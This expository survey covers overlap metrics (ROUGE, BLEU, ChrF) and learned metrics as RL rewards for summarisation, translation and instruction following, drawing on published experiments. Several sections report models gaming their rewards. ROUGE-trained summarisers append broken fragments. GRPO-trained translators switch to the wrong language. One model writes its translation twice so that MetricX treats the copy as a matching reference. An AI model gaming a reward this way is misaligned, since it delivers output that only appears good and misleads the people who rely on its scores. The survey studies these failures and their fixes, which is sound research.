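The input determines the right words for a summary less than for a caption but more than for a story. An article supplies the facts, but two people who summarise it will choose different ones and word them differently. In the late 2010s, researchers trained summarisers directly on ROUGE and reached record ROUGE scores, but people sometimes found the text barely readable. Recent summarisers more often learn from reward models or other learned judges, and ROUGE tends to be one of several terms in the reward.

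### Mixing ROUGE-L with likelihood training

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the sites publish with each article, and average 53 tokens.

After SFT, the team used self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues had introduced for image captions. For each article $x$, the model writes two summaries. One, $\hat y$, is greedy, meaning that the model takes the most probable token at every step. The other, $y^s$, is a random sample. The loss to minimise is

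$$L_{rl}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

where $r$ is the ROUGE-L score against the reference. If the sample scores 0.45 and the greedy summary 0.40, the bracket is −0.05, and lowering the loss makes the sample more likely. If the sample scores only 0.35, training makes it less likely. The greedy summary serves as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO.

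Paulus and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of this loss and the ordinary SFT loss $L_{ml}$, which is the negative log-probability of the reference:

$$L_{mixed}=\gamma L_{rl}+(1-\gamma)L_{ml},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

For 100 test articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

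| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (SFT) | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and the worst human ratings. Its ROUGE-2 also rose, so an evaluation with all three ROUGE scores would not have revealed the problem. The model's most common fault was a run of short, truncated sentences towards the end of a summary. One sample, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts with a sentence and a half copied almost word for word from the article, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in stray words and full stops. That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50, while the SFT model's summary of the same article had 42 and the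 mixed model's had 44.

The formula for ROUGE-L shows why such endings raise the score. With $\ell$ matched words, an answer of length $c$ and a reference of length $r$, the balanced score is $2\ell/(c+r)$. Appending a word adds 1 to $c$, and also adds 1 to $\ell$ if the word extends the match. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of extending the match is above $\ell/(c+r)$, half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding any word with more than about a 20% chance of a match raises the expected score, whether or not the word completes a sentence. When the team also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

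The mixture kept 1.4 of the 3.6 points that the reward alone had added to ROUGE-L, and it restored readability. It scored only about 0.3 points above SFT in the human ratings, which is much weaker evidence than the 2.6-point drop under the reward alone. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, mixing lowered ROUGE-L by just 0.2 points compared with the reward alone, but nobody rated those summaries.

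The likelihood term helps because it trains the model to predict the next word that a person wrote. After "Lewis Hamilton has", a person writes a verb. A model that has learned to stop there gives the verb a low probability. The SFT loss for that word is 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Under ROUGE-L, a summary that leaves out the verb loses at most one matching word.

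The likelihood term still matters at a weight of 0.0016 because the two losses differ in size. The reward term is multiplied by the gap between two ROUGE scores, perhaps a few hundredths, and much of its effect cancels out because it pushes the model towards some samples and away from others. The likelihood term always pushes the model towards human text. It works much like the KL penalty, but it keeps the model close to the references rather than to its own earlier state.

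Neither term measures factual accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button article reads "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false. The SFT model's summary also includes a made-up visit to Azerbaijan. The crowdworkers did not rate accuracy separately, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the training made the summaries more accurate.

### Rewarding summaries that answer questions

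Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, looked for a reward that depends more on content. They made fill-in questions by hiding a named entity in a sentence from the article. A question-answering model then tries to recover the entity from the summary alone. One score is the word overlap between the model's answer and the hidden entity, and the other is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the right answer. Neither score needs a reference summary, because the questions come from the article.

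The team compared these scores with the ratings that Paulus's crowdworkers had given. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. The confidence score did better, at 0.33 and 0.31, though that is still weak. Scialom and colleagues then used some of the same ratings to fit a combined reward:

$$0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L}+2.27\,\text{confidence}+0.64\,\text{answer overlap}$$

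They trained copies of a newer summariser on ROUGE-L alone, on this fitted reward, and on the same three scores with equal weights. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
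| Equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus test articles | 42.74 | 17.25 | 37.96 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference | – | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Using ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-L by 4.2 points but cut readability from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries tended to start sensibly and drift into meaningless text as they grew longer, as expected when appending words can raise the score. This time ROUGE-2 and the question-answering scores fell, so the problem was visible in other automatic scores.

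The rewards that included question answering raised relevance by 0.4 to 1.0 points, but none of them improved readability. The largest gain came from also training on the test articles, without their reference summaries. A user who already has the articles could do the same, but the extra training gives that model an advantage over the others in the table.

All of these runs, including the ROUGE-L run, used the mixed objective, so adding a likelihood term does not guarantee readable text. The term's weight also matters, which complicates the comparison here. Scialom and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 for the question-answering rewards and took this as a sign that those rewards depend less on likelihood training. The formula implies the opposite, because the two terms have equal weight at 0.5, while at Paulus's 0.9984 the reward term has 624 times the weight of the likelihood term. Scialom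 and colleagues don't give $\gamma$ for the ROUGE-L run, in which they followed Paulus. If they used his value, part of the collapse in readability is due to the weaker likelihood term and not to ROUGE.

The equal-weights and fitted-weights runs share the same $\gamma$, so comparing them is fairer. ROUGE-L has 33% of the total weight in the equal-weights run and 23% in the fitted-weights run, and raters scored the equal-weights model's summaries one point lower for readability. The weights on the other two scores also differ, but the result fits the suspicion that ROUGE-L made the summaries less readable.

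### Best-of-N selection as a test of the metric

When a model trained on ROUGE writes bad summaries, the training may be at fault rather than the metric, since the outcome depends on the baseline, the learning rate, the weight of the likelihood term and the length of the run. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) removes these factors by using best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model generates N summaries of the same text, a program scores them with the metric, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output.

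Nothing about the model changes, so every candidate is a summary that it would sometimes have written anyway. Only the ranking of the candidates matters, so the scale of the metric has no effect. And N alone sets how hard the selection pushes. The KL divergence between the selected summaries and the model's ordinary output is

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048.

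The OpenAI team used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. For each post, they sampled up to N = 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and selected the one that scored highest under either ROUGE or one of three reward models. They then asked people how the selected summaries compared with the writers' own.

All the curves start from the same point, because with N = 1 there is nothing to select. As N grows, selection by ROUGE peaks sooner than selection by the reward models, at a substantially lower preference rate, and then declines much faster. If a higher ROUGE score always went with equal or better average quality, extra candidates could not make the output worse. The decline therefore means that among the top-scoring candidates, more overlap with the reference goes with a worse summary.

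ROUGE performed worse than the reward models in this comparison despite a large advantage. It compares each candidate with the summary that the post's writer wrote, whereas the reward models use only the post and the candidate.

Best-of-N also tests a reward under fairly weak optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues' final 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, ended at a KL divergence of 18 from its SFT starting point, far more than selecting the best of 2,048 samples produces. However, they found that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward, so best-of-N results are still informative about training.

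ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. When people compared two summaries from SFT models, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models agreed with people 62% of the time. A plausible reason is that weak models often miss the point of a post, which word overlap can detect, while the differences between better models' summaries don't show up in word overlap.

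### What replaced ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on about 65,000 human choices between pairs of summaries. They then used PPO to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Longer summaries explain some, but not all, of the gains from human feedback. The models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models, even though people preferred their summaries.

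The reward models could be over-optimised too. As the team weakened the KL penalty while optimising against an earlier reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher predicted scores were associated with lower human preference.

The same team found that its labelers rated the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles above the reference summaries used in the earlier ROUGE experiments, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of that gap comes from length, and adjusting for it lowers the opening sentences' score to 5.68. But in 20 of 143 comparisons the labelers preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of those 20 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article, errors that a model with a perfect ROUGE score would reproduce.

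In medical summarisation, ROUGE can reflect the reproduction of facts unsupported by the input more than the recovery of supported ones. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) finds no identifiable support in the model's input for most of the facts in physicians' discharge summaries. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L has a correlation of 0.49 with reproducing these unsupported facts and only 0.10 with recovering the supported ones. For a medical model, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.21. The study did not involve training on ROUGE, but such training would give a model an incentive to guess what the physician wrote.

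### ROUGE in recent reward mixtures

Some developers still train on ROUGE, usually with GRPO and a pretrained model. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Spanish Clinical Case Report Summarization*, Grazhdanski (2025) rewarded an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 1.5 times ROUGE-L, plus 3 times BERTScore, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. On validation data, ROUGE-L rose from 0.280 to 0.295. Precision rose, but recall fell from 0.43 to 0.37, so the summaries covered less of the reference's wording. In *Team XSZ at BioLaySumm2025*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) combined ROUGE-L with scores for factuality and readability. Both papers report only scores that were also in the reward, so the results can't show whether readers would have noticed an improvement.

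Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, evaluated summaries with measures separate from the rewards. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 to summarise English chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset, after supervised fine-tuning on the same task. They tried two rewards. The first combined BERTScore, ROUGE and closeness to the reference's length. The second added to these a learned judge's score for coverage, correct inference, faithfulness and conciseness. For evaluation, they used one model to measure the share of each summary's claims that the conversation supports, and another to estimate human preference.

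| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Supported claims | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and length reward | 50.78 | 47.58 | 0.685 | 0.488 |
| With the learned judge added | 49.78 | 46.43 | 0.835 | 0.668 |
| Human references | – | – | 0.755 | 0.497 |

Adding the judge lowered ROUGE-1 by one point and raised the share of supported claims by 15 percentage points. With the overlap reward alone, the model's summaries contained more unsupported claims than the human references. Mei and colleagues give no SAMSum results for the model after SFT alone, so it is unclear whether training on overlap made faithfulness worse or failed to improve it. No people rated the summaries, and the judge's criteria resemble what the two evaluation models measure, which probably inflates the scores of the model trained with the judge.

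Results were more mixed in a contest to summarise clinical case reports. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) reports that a GRPO system trained on lexical and factual-consistency scores beat the runner-up in English on ROUGE-1, by 0.44 to 0.38. But a language model judge rated its summaries lower than the runner-up's for completeness (0.83 against 0.94) and faithfulness (0.73 against 0.76). In Catalan and Italian, the same team beat its nearest rival on ROUGE-1 and both judge scores. The teams used different models and methods, so these differences may have little to do with the reward.

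ROUGE is safer as the only reward when the model cannot write its own sentences. *LexLattice* (2026) describes a system that builds a summary by selecting paragraphs from the document and uses the average of three ROUGE scores as its reward. Such a system may select the wrong paragraphs, but it cannot learn to write the fragments that spoiled the earlier summaries.

Other developers still compare the output with a reference, but by factual claims instead of words. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o extracts the claims from a generated clinical note, and the reward balances their precision and recall against a list of reference claims. Writing "acid" for "base" would then make a whole claim wrong, whereas ROUGE would count only one wrong word. Other rewards measure faithfulness to the source instead. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026)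 shows that models can raise these rewards by copying from the source, and that common defences only shift the problem elsewhere.

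## BLEU as the reward in machine translation

A translator has to convey everything in the source sentence, while a summariser chooses what to keep. Two good translations therefore tend to share more words than two good summaries, which should make BLEU a safer reward for translation than ROUGE is for summarisation. None of the papers below reports that a BLEU reward led to gibberish. But a gain in BLEU is hard to interpret, because the model may be translating better or may only be giving more probability to translations that were already its most likely.

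### Google's 2016 system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes one of the first large neural translators. The Google team trained it with SFT on 36 million English–French sentence pairs and then refined it with reinforcement learning. Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, they used a variant, GLEU, as the reward. It counts all runs of one to four words together and takes the smaller of precision and recall:

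$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right)$$

Pooling the counts removes the need for smoothing, and taking the minimum penalises outputs that are too short or too long. Neither change helps the score detect a wrong word. In the lactate example, each text has 30 n-grams. The wrong answer shares 20 of them with the reference and gets a GLEU score of 0.67, while the correct paraphrase shares 4 and gets 0.13.

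For each source sentence, the team sampled 15 translations and used their average reward as the baseline. They also kept the SFT objective in the mixture, with a weight of 0.017. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on English to German. The team then combined eight English–French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

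| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, SFT only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points from reinforcement learning would have added about 0.14 rating points, but the rating didn't rise. The team suggested that 500 sentences were too few, that the BLEU gain was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU did not match what the raters valued. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

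Part of the BLEU gain was also available without any training, by adjusting the search the system uses to find a probable translation. The team had added two corrections to this search, one for length and one that favours translations covering the whole source. On development data, reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU points with the plain search but only 0.8 with the best settings of the corrections. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on the stronger systems that followed.

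### The same gain from a constant reward

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues tested whether the reward caused the gains. They trained a German-to-English model with SFT and refined it with REINFORCE, using expected BLEU as the reward. Then they repeated the refinement with a reward of 1 for every output.

| Training | BLEU |
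|---|---|
| SFT only | 30.31 |
| Expected-BLEU reward | 30.73 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

A constant reward, which doesn't distinguish good translations from bad ones, produced almost the same improvement as the BLEU reward. Choshen and colleagues attribute this to the "peakiness effect", in which the model concentrates probability on the words it already ranks highest. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 on average after training with the BLEU reward.

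A constant reward can still make a model favor its most probable word even more. Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 0.9 and word B a probability of 0.1, and either one earns a reward of 1. About nine samples in ten are A, and each raises A's probability slightly. The tenth is B, which pushes A's probability down nine times as hard, because REINFORCE makes larger changes for improbable words. These changes cancel out over many samples, but training rarely visits the same point in the same sentence more than a few times. In most cases, the model therefore samples only A, and A's probability rises.

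Sharpening the model's probability distribution over each next word can raise BLEU even if the model has learned nothing new about translation. The search compares whole sentences by their probability, so sharpening can change which sentence it selects.

The experiments also suggest that the BLEU reward added so little because training rarely sampled the reference's word when the model ranked it low. When the model did not rank that word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, Choshen and colleagues gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start a reward of 1, and all others 0. The correct token reached first place within 100,000 steps only if it started in second. If it started below fourth, its probability had barely risen after a million steps, roughly the number they estimate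 for real training.

### When the reward matters

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that Choshen's model had little left to learn because its reinforcement learning used the same kind of text as its SFT. They compared two German-to-English models, both refined and tested on IWSLT14, a dataset of transcribed talks. One had already trained on IWSLT14, while the other had trained on WMT15, a collection with other kinds of text, so the talks were a new domain for it. The last column shows how much the average probability of the model's top-ranked word rose in the new domain.

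| Training | BLEU, familiar domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training with BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| SFT on the talks | – | 29.38 | 25% |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the model more than any other method, but it made the translations worse at the usual learning rate and raised BLEU by only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. The BLEU reward raised BLEU by between 2.3 and 6.7 points, depending on the algorithm. The difference is strong evidence that sharpening alone does not explain gains of that size.

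The results on the familiar domain are less conclusive. The constant reward gained 0.01 points there, compared with 0.41 in Choshen's experiment, but it raised the top word's probability by only 1%, so that run was a weak test of the peakiness effect. Gains of half a point or less on familiar text may still come partly from that effect.

The algorithm mattered almost as much as the reward. BLEU is never negative, so REINFORCE without a baseline makes even poor translations more likely, though by less than good ones. Subtracting a running average of the reward makes below-average translations less likely, and this added almost two points in the new domain. Minimum risk training samples several translations of each sentence (five here) and compares each one's reward with their weighted average. It performed best, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not always maximise the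 expected reward.

A constant reward would make every advantage zero under GRPO, so the comparable control is a random reward. Researchers have since tried this control in instruction following.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's result shows that the reward can matter, but BLEU was both the reward and the test, and no person judged the translations. SFT on the same talks beat every form of reinforcement learning by at least 2.3 BLEU points. Since a BLEU reward needs reference translations, a developer who had them could have used SFT instead. Kiegeland and Kreutzer see more potential for reinforcement learning where people can rate translations but no references exist.

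### BLEU and a learned metric on large language models

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5, a large language model, with GRPO on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese, without SFT or a KL penalty. The model had to write its reasoning and then a translation in a fixed format. The reward was 1 plus a quality score if the format was correct, and −3 otherwise.

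They tried three quality scores: BLEU, COMETKiwi, and the sum of the two. COMETKiwi is a network that was trained on human quality ratings and reads the source and the translation but no reference. They also evaluated every model with XCOMET, a learned metric that uses the reference. The results below are for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | BLEU, into Chinese | COMETKiwi, into Chinese | XCOMET, into Chinese | BLEU, into English | COMETKiwi, into English | XCOMET, into English |
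|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

In translation into Chinese, the BLEU reward added nine BLEU points but only 0.4 XCOMET points. Into English, it added five BLEU points and lowered both learned scores by almost three points. The COMETKiwi reward raised the learned scores in both directions but lowered BLEU, by eight points into Chinese. In the samples Feng and colleagues print, the BLEU-trained model translates literally, the COMETKiwi-trained model translates more freely, and the model trained on both falls in between.

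When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on parallel text (SFT), it scored 2.7 to 4.1 points higher than the BLEU-trained model on the learned metrics COMETKiwi and XCOMET in both translation directions. On three language pairs that were not in the training data, the BLEU-trained model averaged 76.6 on XCOMET, compared with 78.5 for the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size and 82.4 for the COMETKiwi-trained model.

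All of these scores are automatic, and XCOMET is not a neutral measure because it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and probably shares some of its biases. The drop in learned scores under the BLEU reward is still cause for concern, because a general improvement in translation should have raised them.

The mixed reward gave the most useful result. Training with it raised BLEU more than training with BLEU alone, in both translation directions and at both model sizes, and kept most of the gain in the learned scores. This may be because BLEU can't distinguish well between translations that share few words with the reference, while COMETKiwi can still rank them, which would give training a better signal on difficult sentences.

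Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Translation with Thought* that BLEU fell quickly when they trained a model on a learned metric alone. They call this reward hacking, because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. A fall in BLEU alone doesn't prove reward hacking, since a good free translation can also score low, but copying source words is plainly a failure. Adding BLEU to the reward made both BLEU and the learned metric rise.

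### How models exploit learned metrics

A translation into the wrong language shares almost no words with the reference, so BLEU gives it a score near zero. Learned metrics can be much more lenient. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward added a Japanese readability score to the score from BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation's meaning with the reference. A three-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. It rewrote one sentence in simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation by a model trained with their modified method scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

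Ichihara and colleagues trace the failure to how GRPO combines rewards. It adds them up first and standardises the total, so the reward that varies most within a group dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i^{MO}=\sum_{k}\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

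where $r_{k,i}$ is the score of answer $i$ on reward $k$. Both rewards in the example then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. If the English and Japanese outputs above formed a group of two, ordinary GRPO would give the English one +1 and the Japanese one −1. MO-GRPO would give both 0, because each wins on one reward. It removes the incentive to write English in this case, but does not create one to write Japanese.

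They repeated the experiment with Chinese as the target language and a different readability score. They also tried heavily penalizing non-Chinese outputs. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those of the original Llama model.

| Training | Outputs not in Chinese | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
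| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Under ordinary GRPO, two-thirds of the outputs were not in Chinese, yet the average BLEURT score fell only from 0.69 to 0.62. Adding the language penalty to ordinary GRPO fixed the problem almost as well as the new method did. However, developers can write a penalty only for a failure they already know about, and separate standardisation helped without that knowledge.

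In that experiment, the readability score created the incentive and BLEURT was too weak to counter it. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show that a learned translation metric can cause the same failure by itself. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few reference translations, so they used MetricX, which can score a translation from the source alone. After GRPO training on this reward, an eight-billion-parameter LLaMAX model wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language, up from 8%.

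A small Qwen model exploited a different weakness. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the translation in its input, and the model learned to write its translation twice in every output, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a matching reference. Liu and colleagues also saw models paraphrase the source text in the source language, add content or leave content out.

Their repair, WALAR, adds two checks:

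$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ \text{MetricX}+20\cdot\dfrac{2a}{m+n} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

MetricX ranges from −25 to 0 here. The source has $m$ tokens, the translation has $n$, and $a$ is the number of pairs that an embedding model classifies as similar in meaning. The fraction has the same form as ROUGE-L, but it compares the translation with the source and matches meanings across languages. It falls if the translation omits or adds material.

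The table gives averages for translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is BLEU with a tokeniser that works across languages. Outputs in the wrong language get the minimum XCOMET score. The lengths come from a separate count of error types.

| Reward | spBLEU | XCOMET | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.73 | 65.73 | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 40 |
| MetricX + language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 79 |
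| WALAR | 18.11 | 70.25 | 65 |
| Reference translations | – | – | 62 |

With only the language check, XCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by three, because the model added content that wasn't in the source. XCOMET scored this model slightly above the WALAR model, whose translations were close to the references in length. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20, partly because training on one learned metric can inflate scores on others. Human judges preferred WALAR's translations to the original model's in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and rated 34% as ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

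Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which an overlap score is a minor part of the reward. After SFT, the team trained Gemma 3 on five rewards: MetricX, a model that marks individual translation errors, a judge of naturalness, a general reward model and ChrF, which measures the overlap of short runs of characters. Only ChrF uses the reference translations, which another model wrote. For seven of ten language pairs, professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in the trained model's output than in that of the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two models were about level on the two pairs with German as the target, and the trained model was worse at Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names, although its other kinds of error decreased. A wrong name may change only a few characters of a sentence, so ChrF would do little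 to prevent it. The evaluation covers SFT and reinforcement learning together, so it can't show what any one reward contributed.

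## BLEU and ROUGE-L against reward models in instruction following and long answers

In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU works well as a reward for teaching a model to follow instructions in general. With their method, BLEUBERI, pretrained models scored nearly as well as copies trained with a reward model. This was surprising because a request such as "plan a week of dinners", unlike a sentence to translate, has thousands of good answers, and two of them may share hardly any wording. In later experiments, however, SFT on the same references usually did as well as BLEU or better, and overlap rewards did little for models that could already follow instructions.

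### How often BLEU picks the answer people prefer

Chang and colleagues started with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. They took 889 prompts on which users clearly preferred one answer, and used other language models to write reference answers. Then they counted how often the user's choice also had the higher BLEU score, which would happen half the time by chance.

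| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues give 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6% in their introduction. With either figure, BLEU's shortfall is small relative to the sampling error of about three points in each percentage.

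BLEU reached high agreement only when its precision and brevity penalty were combined, so its agreement does not come from length alone. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score had the same language headings and figure, 6.1 billion, as the reference. When the reference is a good answer, matching its layout and facts is a reasonable sign of quality.

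The agreement depends heavily on the reference. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one by the small Qwen2.5-0.5B did worse than always choosing the longer answer. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the difference in length between the references and the answers under comparison grew, with a correlation of −0.78. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it is a strong model, were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's.

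The brevity penalty is one possible explanation, because it makes BLEU mostly a measure of length when references are very long. Suppose the two answers have 100 and 120 words. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.72, which gives the longer answer a 31% advantage. With a 450-word reference, the factors are 0.03 and 0.06 and the advantage is 112%, so the shorter answer scores higher only if its precision is more than twice as high.

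Chang and colleagues sorted about 18,000 Chatbot Arena pairs by subject and found that BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same correct answer can be written in ways that share no words, such as "The result is one half" and "x = 0.5".

High agreement on these pairs doesn't guarantee a good reward. The answers came from models from 2023 or earlier, which often made obvious mistakes. In summarisation, ROUGE's agreement with people fell to chance once both summaries came from a good model. GRPO also compares several answers from the same model, which resemble each other more than answers from different models do, so they are probably harder to rank.

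### Training with BLEU as the reward

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from Tulu 3, an open collection of prompts with answers. People wrote 45% of the answers, and language models wrote the rest. The team had the starting model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then ran GRPO for one pass over these prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. A comparison run used the eight-billion-parameter reward model in the table above for its reward.

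The two Qwen models started with no fine-tuning. Llama could hardly answer chat prompts, so it first went through one pass of SFT on all 50,000 examples. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks (MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench), with about 2,100 prompts in total. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The last row shows the version of each model that its developer fine-tuned to follow instructions.

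| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the BLEU reward added 10.3 points and the reward model 11.6. The whole difference comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the smaller Qwen, BLEU added 3.7 points and the reward model 6.1. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, though neither added much more than three points.

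In one translation experiment, a constant reward produced almost the same gain as BLEU. Chang and colleagues ran the equivalent control for GRPO, with random numbers as the reward, and report no meaningful gain on Qwen2.5-7B and a decline on the 3B model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, later repeated the control on the same two models with different prompts and benchmarks. Random rewards added about one point to each model, while BLEU added 20 points to the larger one and 14 to the smaller, so most of the improvement came from the BLEU score.

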